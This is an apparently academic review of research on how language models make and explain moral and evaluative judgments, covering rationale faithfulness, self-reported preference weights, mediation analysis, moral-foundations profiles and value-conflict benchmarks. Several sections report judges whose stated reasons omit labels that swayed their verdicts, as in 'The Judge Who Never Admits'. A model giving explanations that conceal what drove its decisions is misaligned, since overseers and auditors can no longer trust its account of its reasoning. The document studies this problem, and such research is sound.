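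A direct question can also make recognition look better than it is. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time, but recovered both exact counts in only 54.5% of cases and never recognized that two records were equal. The question also points the model to the records, so a model may compare them correctly when asked but make little use of them when it has to decide what happened.

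An experiment with three Qwen models supports this second explanation. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of the records from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Organizing the same facts by source made little further difference. Adding a general principle for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models, although part of this gain may have occurred simply because the models were following an instruction. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to the records under any condition, but the principle made it more sensitive to whether reports came from independent evidence.

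### Influence without citation

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether the reasons models give for judging texts mention what influenced the judgment. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the better of two answers or stories and gave a short reason. An added line labelled the texts by date or author, stating, for example, that one was from 2025 and the other from 1950, and the researchers then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. Neither model's reasons ever mentioned either kind of label.

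A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), covered six models and more kinds of label. It reports how far the labels move the verdicts (the verdict shift rate) and the share of reasons that mention the label (the cue acknowledgment rate). The table shows both for pairs of stories.

| Judge | Recent or old: shift | Recent or old: mentioned (%) | Educated or uneducated author: shift | Educated or uneducated author: mentioned (%) |
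|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the numbers they report are differences in how often the judge chose the first text. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in such a difference, as with the split pairs in the hiring audits, so the reported shifts are lower limits on the share of verdicts that flipped. For Claude 3 Haiku, the dates determined the verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories, and none of the 200 reasons it gave mentioned the dates.

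Models cited the labels more often when they judged factual explanations. Gemma mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, while the dates shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. Those rates are high enough to cover every verdict that the dates changed, but they don't show that the mentions occurred in the pairs where the verdict changed. Both models also cited the author's ethnicity when a label gave it, Gemma in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, although it shifted their verdicts by only 0 and −3 points. Someone who relied on the reasons would have worried about ethnicity, which had no consistent effect, and missed the large effect of the dates in the stories.

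The prompt may partly explain what the judges left out of their reasons. For the factual explanations, it told them to consider correctness and clarity and to give a brief reason, so a reason about clarity follows the instructions. A date can also be relevant, because a scientific explanation from 1950 may be outdated. In that case, the judge can reasonably consider the date, but its mistake is not mentioning the date in its reason. The models tested are also no longer new. The two papers report identical recency results for GPT-4o, so the second is probably not an independent replication.

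### Reasons before and after a choice

The judges in these studies had to give the verdict before the reason. A model writes its text in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have caused it, while one written before the verdict can, because the model reads it when producing the verdict.

The order of reasoning and choice also changes which reasons appear. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine. They asked for reasoning before the choice in one condition and after it in the other. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were about consequences, such as saving the most lives, and eight were about duties, such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law. For each model, the researchers subtracted the share of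 reasons about duties from the share about consequences, so a model that gave three reasons about consequences and two about duties would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The models' reasoning before a choice leaned towards duties, while their explanations afterwards leaned towards consequences. An auditor who read only the explanations would therefore describe the models as more concerned with outcomes than their earlier reasoning suggests. Neither kind of text alone is enough to establish what caused the choice. Reasoning first may also change some choices, so the reasons may differ partly because they support different choices.

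Sorting the reasons into types also adds some uncertainty. Sparing a child "because children are vulnerable" counts as reasoning from duty, while sparing the same child because it has more years to live counts as reasoning from consequences. Gemini's labels agreed well with human labels, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but Samway and colleagues checked this agreement only on reasoning that came before the choice.

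### Measuring whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it cites the considerations that influenced the judgment. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) measure this on ordinary questions, without adding artificial labels. A second model lists the considerations in each question and rewrites the question with one of them changed. The researchers then estimate how much each change affects the tested model's answer and how often that model's explanations imply that the consideration mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two.

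In the illustrative fraud experiment, evidence moved the judgment by 46 points, the amount by 30 and friendship by 10. If the model's explanations cite these factors 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, the correlation between effect and citation rate is 0.94. It is still 0.94 if the model never cites friendship. Explanations can therefore score high while leaving out a factor that affected the judgment, and that factor may be the one an auditor cares about most.

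Matton and colleagues found explanations of this kind when models answered questions designed to reveal social bias. The explanations hid the influence of people's social identity on the answers. On medical questions, the explanations were sometimes misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. The researchers' method depends on how well the second model rewrites the questions, because an accidental change in wording can also change the answer.

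### Stated and estimated weights

A model that cites evidence and friendship as reasons for a judgment may still misstate how much each one counts. Comparing the weights it states with the weights estimated from its choices tests this, but a match doesn't prove that the model is reporting its own weights. If its stated weights and its choices both favour price over colour when buying a car, the stated weights may just repeat what most people prefer.

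Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess:

1. They invented 100 decision tasks, each tied to a character, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. In each task, the options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.
2. They trained the models on 50 choices for each character, or 5,000 in total. The training data contained the choices but never the weights.
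3. They had the trained models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them.
4. In separate conversations, they asked each model ten times per character how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers.

Each character chose the option with the highest weighted sum of attributes, as in the random utility model but without the random term. A character with a negative weight on an attribute preferred less of it, so Macbeth might prefer small condos with low ceilings.

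The training worked, since the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 in GPT-4o and 0.87 in GPT-4o-mini. The weights the models stated correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The trained models also couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

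A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated ones (0.54² = 0.29). This shows some self-knowledge, but an individual stated weight could be badly wrong. The true correlation is probably a little higher, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights, using half the characters as examples and testing on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation the paper cites for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

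The result for new characters is the most useful in practice, because nobody trains models to have the preferences that people want to know about. It is also easier to explain without assuming that the model has self-knowledge. A model guessing what Jean Valjean looks for in a breakfast cereal can use the same common sense both to choose a cereal and to state the weights. Training on reports may have helped by teaching the model to use the scale from −100 to 100 more consistently.

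### Recalling a fact or observing a process

A model may report accurately on its decisions because it observes how it makes them, or because training taught it a fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which it recalls when asked. Plunkett and colleagues leave open which explanation is right, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses this ambiguity to argue against treating the result as introspection.

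Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own. The experiment with random weights does well on the first condition, but it doesn't test the second, because recalling a fact about Macbeth needs no more self-observation than recalling the capital of France.

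A recalled fact may be good enough for someone who only wants to know the weights. The difference matters if later training changes the model's choices, because a report based on observing the decision would change with them, while a stored fact could stay the same and become false. The experiment also concerns lasting preferences, so it can't show whether a model knows what decided one particular answer.

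Singh and colleagues showed that a model's report about its internal state can easily seem more specific than it is. In an earlier experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic, Claude models sometimes noticed when researchers had altered their internal activity by adding a pattern that represents a concept. Singh and colleagues added a comparison in which they left the internal activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often described this, too, as tampering with their thoughts. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. The models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model from the original experiment, which might have done better.

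*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looked for evidence in the models' internal workings. The researchers repeated the training on random preferences with open Qwen3 models, whose parameters they could inspect. After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. The smaller models learned to choose nearly as well but did not learn to report their weights accurately, and two of them tended to state the opposite of the weights they used.

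A language model processes text through a series of layers, and where it stored the preferences seemed to affect how accurately it reported them. In the version that reported accurately, the learned preferences were stored five or six layers earlier than in the version that didn't. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model while changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports were much more accurate than when they changed all 40. One explanation is that the parts of the model that put information into words can only use preferences that are available early enough.

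Next, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small additions to the model. Both versions in each pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For every version, the researchers estimated how much each part of the addition contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average cosine similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. As a check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other task. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

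These results weaken the idea that the model stores one set of preferences for choosing and a separate description of them for reporting. They don't establish introspection in the strong sense, because a single stored preference could produce both the choice and the report without the model representing its own decision process. The accurate reporters were also all built on the version with 3,000 training steps, and the inaccurate ones all on the version with 1,000, so some other change during training could have raised the similarity.

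The measure can't yet be used to certify that an individual model reports accurately. Among accurate reporters, the similarity had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a model one standard deviation below their average scores 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate reporter. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is weak evidence that a report is inaccurate.

### Effects that pass through an intermediate step

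Models often work in stages. For example, one model may summarize an applicant's résumé, and another may read the summary and decide whether to interview the applicant. The applicant's name could then affect the decision directly or by changing the summary. The summary is a mediator, an intermediate step through which a consideration affects a judgment. Mediation analysis divides the total effect between the two routes.

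Suppose the second model sees both the name and the summary. It invites 50% of applicants with name A and 40% of otherwise identical applicants with name B, a total effect of 10 points. The experimenter then pairs name A with the summaries that the first model wrote for name B, and the rate is 44%. Changing only the name therefore adds 4 points, and changing the summary as well adds another 6. In symbols,

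$$Y(A,M_A)-Y(B,M_B)=\big[Y(A,M_B)-Y(B,M_B)\big]+\big[Y(A,M_A)-Y(A,M_B)\big]$$

$$50-40=(44-40)+(50-44)$$

where *Y* is the interview rate for a given name and summary, and *M* with a letter is the summary written for that name. The first bracket is the direct effect and the second is the indirect, or mediated, effect. Here 60% of the total passes through the summary.

This division can depend on which name the experimenter holds fixed. If name B gets 46% with the summaries for name A, the summary is worth 6 points under either name. If it gets 42%, the name and the summary interact, and the summary is worth only 2 points under name B but still 6 under name A. Reporting all four rates shows whether the summary's effect differs between the names.

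Researchers who study people can rarely observe the mixed case, so they estimate the two links separately. Suppose name A raises the share of enthusiastic summaries by 20 percentage points, and applicants with enthusiastic summaries get interviews 30 points more often than others with the same name. The mediated effect is then 0.20 × 30 = 6 points. This calculation assumes that no hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. Résumé quality could violate this assumption, because stronger applicants are more likely to get both enthusiastic summaries and interviews. If 20 of the 30 points come from the applicants' quality, the summary itself adds only 10, and the mediated effect is 0.20 × 10 = 2 points.

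This problem remains even when names are assigned at random, because the summaries are not. With models, the experimenter can also randomize the summaries by choosing at random which one the second model reads. The same approach works for reasoning that comes before a verdict. An experimenter can take the reasoning a model wrote about a stranger's fraud, remove any mention of the relation, and insert it into the case about a friend. If this moves the verdict most of the way to the one for a stranger, most of friendship's effect on the verdict comes through the reasoning.

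### A name's route through a résumé summary

The name audits described earlier measured the gap in final decisions. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined the intermediate step of summarizing résumés. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries of artificial résumés matched to real job postings. Each pairing of résumé and posting had eight versions that differed only in the applicant's name, which was associated with one of four racial groups and one of two sexes. The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to assess how well the applicant suited the job.

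Average summary length differed between groups by less than one word, and average emotional tone by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual content also stayed largely the same. The assessments varied more, but mainly in a small number of unusually favourable or unfavourable summaries, and most clearly in the three open models. To separate this variation from chance, the researchers generated every summary twice and compared the differences between names with the differences between runs.

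The changed assessments then made a model's simulated hiring decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. The average mediated effect can therefore be close to zero even though some applicants receive a different assessment because of their name. To detect this, an auditor has to count changes in individual decisions as well as compare interview rates between groups.

Nearly all of the summaries left out the applicant's first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. If a company passes only such a summary to the next stage, the name can affect the decision only through the summary's content. Hiding names from the person or model that makes the decision would then offer no protection, so the company would have to remove the name before the first model reads the résumé.

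### Components of moral judgment inside a model

The mediator can also be a component of the model. In an open model, a researcher can run the fraud case with documents, record the component's values, and copy them into a run with only a rumour. If documents raise the probability of "report" by 10 points and the copied values alone raise it by 6, the component accounts for about 6 points of the effect. Because the researcher sets the mediator directly, a hidden common cause is no longer the main concern. But the copied values may produce a combination that never occurs in normal use, and components can interact just as names and summaries do.

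Even a component that accounts for much of the effect may not be specifically moral. It could respond to moral content, such as one person deceiving another, but it could also respond to any normative judgment, including the judgment that a sentence is ungrammatical, or to cue words such as "wrong" and "guilty". Ordinary moral stories contain all three, so testing with them alone can't show which one the component responds to.

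Researchers can test what a model component responds to by using sentences that separate moral content, other norms and cue words. "He told his sister the money was gone and kept it" describes a deception without condemning it. "This sentence should end with a full stop" is normative but not moral. "She took the wrong key" contains the cue word "wrong" but makes no moral judgment. A component that is active for the key sentence but not for the deception is detecting words. A component that is active for both the deception and the full-stop sentence is responding either to norms in general or to both kinds of content, and the researcher needs more examples to tell which.

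Singh and colleagues reexamined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that one loves her or hates her. The original researchers had grouped the descriptions by the main direction in which the model's internal activity varied, and the model could predict the groups for new descriptions after seeing some examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the groups at least as well from the average of the word representations, taken before the model had processed the words in context. An internal pattern found in moral sentences may therefore follow the vocabulary closely. To show that it tracks a moral judgment, researchers would need cases in which the same words support opposite verdicts, as in "he hit the man who attacked her" and "he attacked the man who hit her".

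## How comparable models differ

Two models can give the same advice about most frauds but respond differently to friendship or weak evidence. Which models count as comparable depends on what the comparison should hold constant. A buyer might choose between models of similar capability, but their developers may have used different data and methods. Models of the same generation could have been trained on much of the same public text. Models from one developer often share rules about how to behave. Models with the same base weights share the first stage of training, so any difference between them must come from later training or from the software around them.

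### Leniency, weight and consistency

Suppose model A recommends reporting 20% of frauds when the only evidence is a rumour and 80% when there are documents. Model B recommends reporting 35% and 95%. Documents add 60 points in both models, but B is 15 points stricter with either kind of evidence. Model C recommends reporting 40% and 60%, so it is as strict as A on average but gives evidence less weight.

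Model D also recommends reporting in 40% and 60% of cases, but for a different reason. It answers as A does in one call out of three and picks at random in the other two. With a rumour, A recommends reporting 20% of the time, so D's rate is (2/3) × 50 + (1/3) × 20 = 40%. D therefore differs from A in consistency. C and D have the same figures for evidence, but their responses to other attributes can distinguish them. Random answers shrink all of D's effects to a third of A's, whereas C may respond to the amount as strongly as A does. Repeating each case also reveals D's inconsistency. If D's seemingly random choices depend on the order of the options, swapping the options reveals this instead.

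Two models can differ in these ways and still agree on most cases. Suppose two models advise on whether to report a colleague in 1,000 cases of fraud. In 800 the answer is easy and both models give it. In the 200 hard cases, model A always recommends reporting, while model B does so only when the colleague is a stranger rather than a friend. If half the hard cases involve friends, the models disagree on 100 cases and agree on 90% of the total, even though friendship completely decides B's answer in the hard cases and has no effect on A's.

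Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem. If both models report half of the easy cases, A reports 600 frauds and B reports 500, so they would agree on half the cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which researchers usually read as strong agreement. Two models with identical weights that answer the hard cases at random would also agree on about 90% of all cases. To identify the kind of difference, the experimenter needs many hard cases in which friendship is randomized.

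### Testing the difference itself

Suppose friendship lowers the rate of reporting by 10 points in model A and by 6 points in model B, each with a standard error of 4. The effect is significant in A (10/4 = 2.5) but not in B (6/4 = 1.5). The difference between the effects is 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 if the estimates are independent. The data are therefore compatible with equal effects, or even a larger effect in B, and don't show that only A favours friends.

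In the hiring audit of fourteen models, seven of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured Black-sounding names, but this likewise doesn't show that those seven differ from the other six.

The right test uses the interaction between model and attribute. With the answers of both models in one regression,

$$Y=\alpha+\beta F+\gamma B+\delta\,(F\times B)+\varepsilon$$

where *F* is 1 for a friend and *B* is 1 for an answer from model B. In the example, β is −10, the effect in model A, and δ is +4, the amount by which B's effect differs from it. The coefficient γ is the difference in strictness when the colleague is a stranger. The claim that the models weigh friendship differently is a claim about δ.

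Both models should judge the same scenarios. Friendship may matter more in some workplaces than in others, and comparing the models within each scenario removes the variation they share. If their effects have a correlation of 0.9 across scenarios, the standard error of the difference falls from 5.7 to √(32 − 2 × 0.9 × 16) = 1.8, and the same 4-point difference, which two separate analyses would miss, becomes significant.

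Detecting a difference between two models takes more data than detecting an effect within one. If the estimates are independent and the difference is half as large as the effect, it takes eight times as many scenarios per model. Comparing many models also produces false positives. Twenty-one models form 210 pairs, and about ten of these would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance alone, so researchers should test all the interaction terms together before comparing individual pairs.

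Whether two models differ can also depend on the scale. If friendship lowers reporting from 50% to 25% in one model and from 90% to 75% in another, the effects are 25 and 15 percentage points, but the odds of reporting fall by a factor of three in both. Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many more friends will go unreported, while odds suit a researcher who wants to know whether friendship affects both models equally strongly.

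### Reference levels and marginal means

An AMCE compares a level with a baseline, so a difference between two models at the baseline spreads to every other level. Suppose an experiment includes three kinds of evidence, and the models recommend reporting at these rates:

| Evidence | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| rumour | 20 | 40 |
| anonymous letter | 40 | 40 |
| documents | 80 | 80 |

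The marginal means in the table show that the models differ only in how they treat a rumour. With rumour as the baseline, however, documents have an AMCE of 60 points in A and 40 in B, and the letter has an AMCE of 20 points in A and 0 in B, so A appears to give more weight to both. With the letter as the baseline, documents have an AMCE of 40 points in both models. The comparison is worse still if two studies chose different baselines, because their AMCEs then measure different contrasts.

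A model's marginal means also reflect how lenient it is overall, which researchers can remove by subtracting the model's overall average. A joint test of all the model-by-level interactions gives the same result whichever level the researcher uses as the baseline.

### Moral foundations in six models

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, traces moral judgments to a few kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. In 2015, Clifford and colleagues published vignettes that each describe a violation of one foundation. In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers (fairness). In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty).

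Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, had six models rate 90 of these vignettes five times each, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Their results separate the three kinds of difference. In the table, the gap is the average rating for violations of care and fairness minus the average for violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Stability is the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from consistent differences between vignettes.

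| Model | Average rating | Gap | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.69 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | 2.29 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 2.27 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 | 2.26 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Grok 3 | 2.26 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.10 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Claude and Grok were equally severe and equally stable, but Claude distinguished much more sharply between harming individuals and betraying groups. Gemini was the most lenient and the least stable. Its stability on the loyalty vignettes was only 0.05, so single ratings are almost useless for determining which of those vignettes it judges more harshly.

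All six gaps were significantly above zero, but this similarity doesn't show how the models differ. Oliver and colleagues tested for differences and found a highly significant interaction between model and foundation, *F*(25, 2580) = 9.47. That result is less certain than it looks, because the 2,580 degrees of freedom come from treating all 2,700 ratings as separate evidence once the regression has allowed for vignettes, models and foundations. A model may react oddly to one particular vignette, and repeating the vignette doesn't average that out.

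A test that allowed for such reactions would have 5 × 84 = 420 degrees of freedom. If the repeats had been identical, *F* would have been 9.47 × 420/2,580, or about 1.5, which is borderline significant. The repeats did vary, so the correct *F* is probably higher, but the result is less certain than the study's p-value suggests. The models also rated each block of 90 vignettes in a chat window, where earlier ratings could influence later ones.

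### Distance from people and distance between models

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, avoided that carryover by sending every question separately. He tested 21 models from six developers on 116 vignettes and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. Models from the same developer tended to have similar profiles.

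Kirgis also reports that models' distance from the human average grows with capability for almost every developer. This can happen without the models moving apart from each other. For example, if people rate a breach of loyalty at 2.0, two older models rate it at 1.8 and 1.4, and their successors both rate it at 1.0, the newer models are further from people but no longer differ from each other. Kirgis describes the movement as mostly in one direction, towards less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty.

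The trend for more capable models to judge less like people needs a better test, because Kirgis infers it from a two-dimensional plot of the ratings, with two to six models per developer. In the study of 52 models, however, larger open models tended to come closer to human answers on Moral Machine dilemmas. The trend may therefore depend on which judgments researchers compare.

Some of the variation may also reflect how lenient each model is overall, rather than how it weights the different foundations. Models that rated violations of care severely also tended to rate violations of sanctity and authority severely, but not violations of fairness, even though moral foundations theory predicts a link between care and fairness. A general tendency to call things wrong would link care to sanctity and authority. Kirgis suggests another reason for the link, that developers are especially concerned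 to avoid toxic output. Subtracting each model's average rating from its scores would show how much of the pattern is specific to particular foundations.

### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

Two models can also give different ratings because they identify different things in a case. One may identify a breach of loyalty but rate it as minor, while the other identifies only a joke. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations for models that judge which of two responses to a user is better. Twenty-one models from seven families, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, judged 50,013 pairs of responses. In separate requests, the models picked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy and factual accuracy.

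The judges agreed more often on attributes than on which response was better overall. Cao and colleagues excluded two small models with severe position bias and found that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of responses offering home workouts, eight of the 19 judges preferred the first and eleven the second, although all 19 found the second more specific and every judge with a stable opinion found the first more insightful.

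The researchers estimated each judge's weights with a logistic regression that predicted its choices from its attribute judgments. Each judge's weights were consistent across two halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. If all the judges had shared the same true weights, estimation error alone would have lowered the correlation to 0.94. Like cosine similarity, this correlation ignores the overall strength of the weights.

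Differences in attribute judgments can't explain why the judges' weights differ. When Cao and colleagues fitted every judge's choices to the same majority opinion about each attribute, the correlation between judges was 0.58. Even two generations of Google's models differed. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more to empathy than to correctness.

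The evidence is weaker for the claim that judges detect the same qualities and only rank them differently. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute only if both judges gave the same answer when the two responses swapped places, which left 22% of the possible comparisons when the judges chose different winners. Without this filter, using the first reading of each pair, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on overall choices, so judges no longer agreed more on attributes. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. Judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy in only 64% of the comparisons that passed the filter, compared with 92% for harmfulness.

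Another check used only cases where two judges agreed on every attribute that both could judge consistently, and where there were at least 20 such attributes. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases. Weighting the attributes differently would produce this result, but so could position bias or chance, because each judge gave its overall verdict only once, with the responses in one order. Collecting the overall verdict in both orders, as with the attributes, would show how much of the 14.5% remains.

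The experiment also did not randomize the attributes. Longer responses tend to be more detailed, so a regression may assign more weight to length for one judge and to detail for another, even if both judges respond to the same thing.

### Requests that set values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for the requests on which models diverge most. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew pairs of values from the list and used other models to write requests that set the two against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Most of the requests were worded to push towards one of the two values.

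Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered requests that researchers wrote to provoke conflicts between two values. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and a model then used the scale to score the answers. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value divided the models more. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement. Because of how the requests were written, that share doesn't estimate how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

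Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. Models from the same developer were less alike on other values, such as social equity. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet also differed by at least three points on one of the values in 9,245 requests, even after the researchers removed similar requests.

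In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, a researcher who signs as Tim asked whether a single ranking of values could explain each model's answers. Tim reanalysed 43,960 of the requests using a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength and uses the logit formula to predict how often one value wins against another. An extra term accounted for requests that favoured one side. In Grok 4, "dramatic craft" was 7.10 above "narrative restraint", so the formula predicts that it wins more than 99.9% of contests in which the request favours neither value. In GPT-4.1 mini the difference was 1.73, which predicts 85%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured restraint.

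The rankings also measure consistency. On requests held back from the fitting, they predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. o4-mini may rank values differently from one context to the next, or it may often satisfy both values about equally, so that small scoring errors decide the winner. The selection of requests probably also affects these figures. Zhang and colleagues kept requests with large disagreement, so models that often differ from the others may look more predictable in this set than they would elsewhere. The exact position of any one value is also uncertain, because the reanalysis included 3,302 values and each was in only about 27 contests on average.

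Tim then tested 20 pairs of values in longer conversations led by another model. Within each model, the stronger value prevailed more often than chance, though less reliably in GPT-4.1 mini. The rankings predicted differences between models for only some model pairs. A model's own priorities therefore carried over to the longer conversations better than the differences between models did, although 20 pairs of values with four runs each are too few to settle this.

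### Duty, outcome and obedience

Newer models also differ in how readily they carry out a request that breaks a rule. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench (2026), for which Benedict Brady wrote 100 everyday scenarios. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified each response, by majority vote, as leaning towards duties or towards outcomes.

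Claude models from version 4.5 onwards leaned most towards duties. Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of the requests that would violate a duty. It differed most from the other models on honesty, where it tended to refuse a task rather than break a norm. Grok 4.2 leaned most towards outcomes and carried out requests that other models refused. The GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes (12.8%) and mostly avoided moral language. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when its standing instructions told it to reason from duties or from outcomes.

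The 24% comes from at most 100 scenarios, so its standard error is at least 4 points and only large differences between models are meaningful. A high score for outcomes is also hard to interpret. When a user asks a model to break a rule to get a good result, a model that weighs consequences will comply, and so will one that does whatever users ask. The Decoder reports that Grok complied with little moral reflection, which fits obedience at least as well as it fits concern for outcomes. Scenarios in which the user insists on following a rule that would lead to a worse result would distinguish the two, because only a model that weighs consequences should object.

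### Where the differences come from

Some differences between models match the documents their developers publish about how the models should behave. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than typical human ones, and honesty is where Claude differed most from the other models. This suggests that the constitution caused the difference but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic's training data and methods also differ from those of its competitors.

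Models trained to follow the same document can also differ. Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with the specification that OpenAI trains them to follow. All five broke it or came close in 0.7% of the requests where their answers were similar and in 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. If the rules were clear, more varied answers should make it more likely that at least one model complied. The researchers conclude that contradictions and ambiguities in the specification let the models diverge. For example, it tells models to assume good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous information, but some requests make it hard to do both.

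Difficulty could also explain the correlation, since a request that is awkward under any set of rules may produce both more violations and more varied answers. The three models that checked compliance agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.42). A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the original passage and on a clearer version, then check whether the clearer rule makes their answers converge.

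*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during the training stages after pretraining. It reports that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, generally set the values. Preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, rarely changed them much afterwards. When the researchers manipulated the values in the comparisons, different optimization algorithms produced different values from the same data. Developers who use the same rules and data but different algorithms could therefore produce models that judge differently.

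This is stronger evidence than the clustering by developer that Kirgis found, because a developer's models usually share training text, rules and methods all at once. He accepts that his design can't identify the stage where the differences arise. Among finished models, pairs that share base weights come closest to an experiment, but the comparison of Hermes and Llama was too noisy to be conclusive.

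To separate the first stage of training from the later ones, researchers could cross them. Suppose they give two base models, X and Y, each of two later training programmes, and measure how far friendship lowers the rate of reporting:

| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| base model X | 20 points | 5 points |
| base model Y | 18 points | 3 points |

Here, switching to the later programme changes the effect by 15 points, while switching the base model changes it by only 2. If base models X and Y responded differently to the programmes, the effect could not be attributed to the programme or the base model alone. The same design can test parts of a programme, such as a passage in the rules or a set of example answers.

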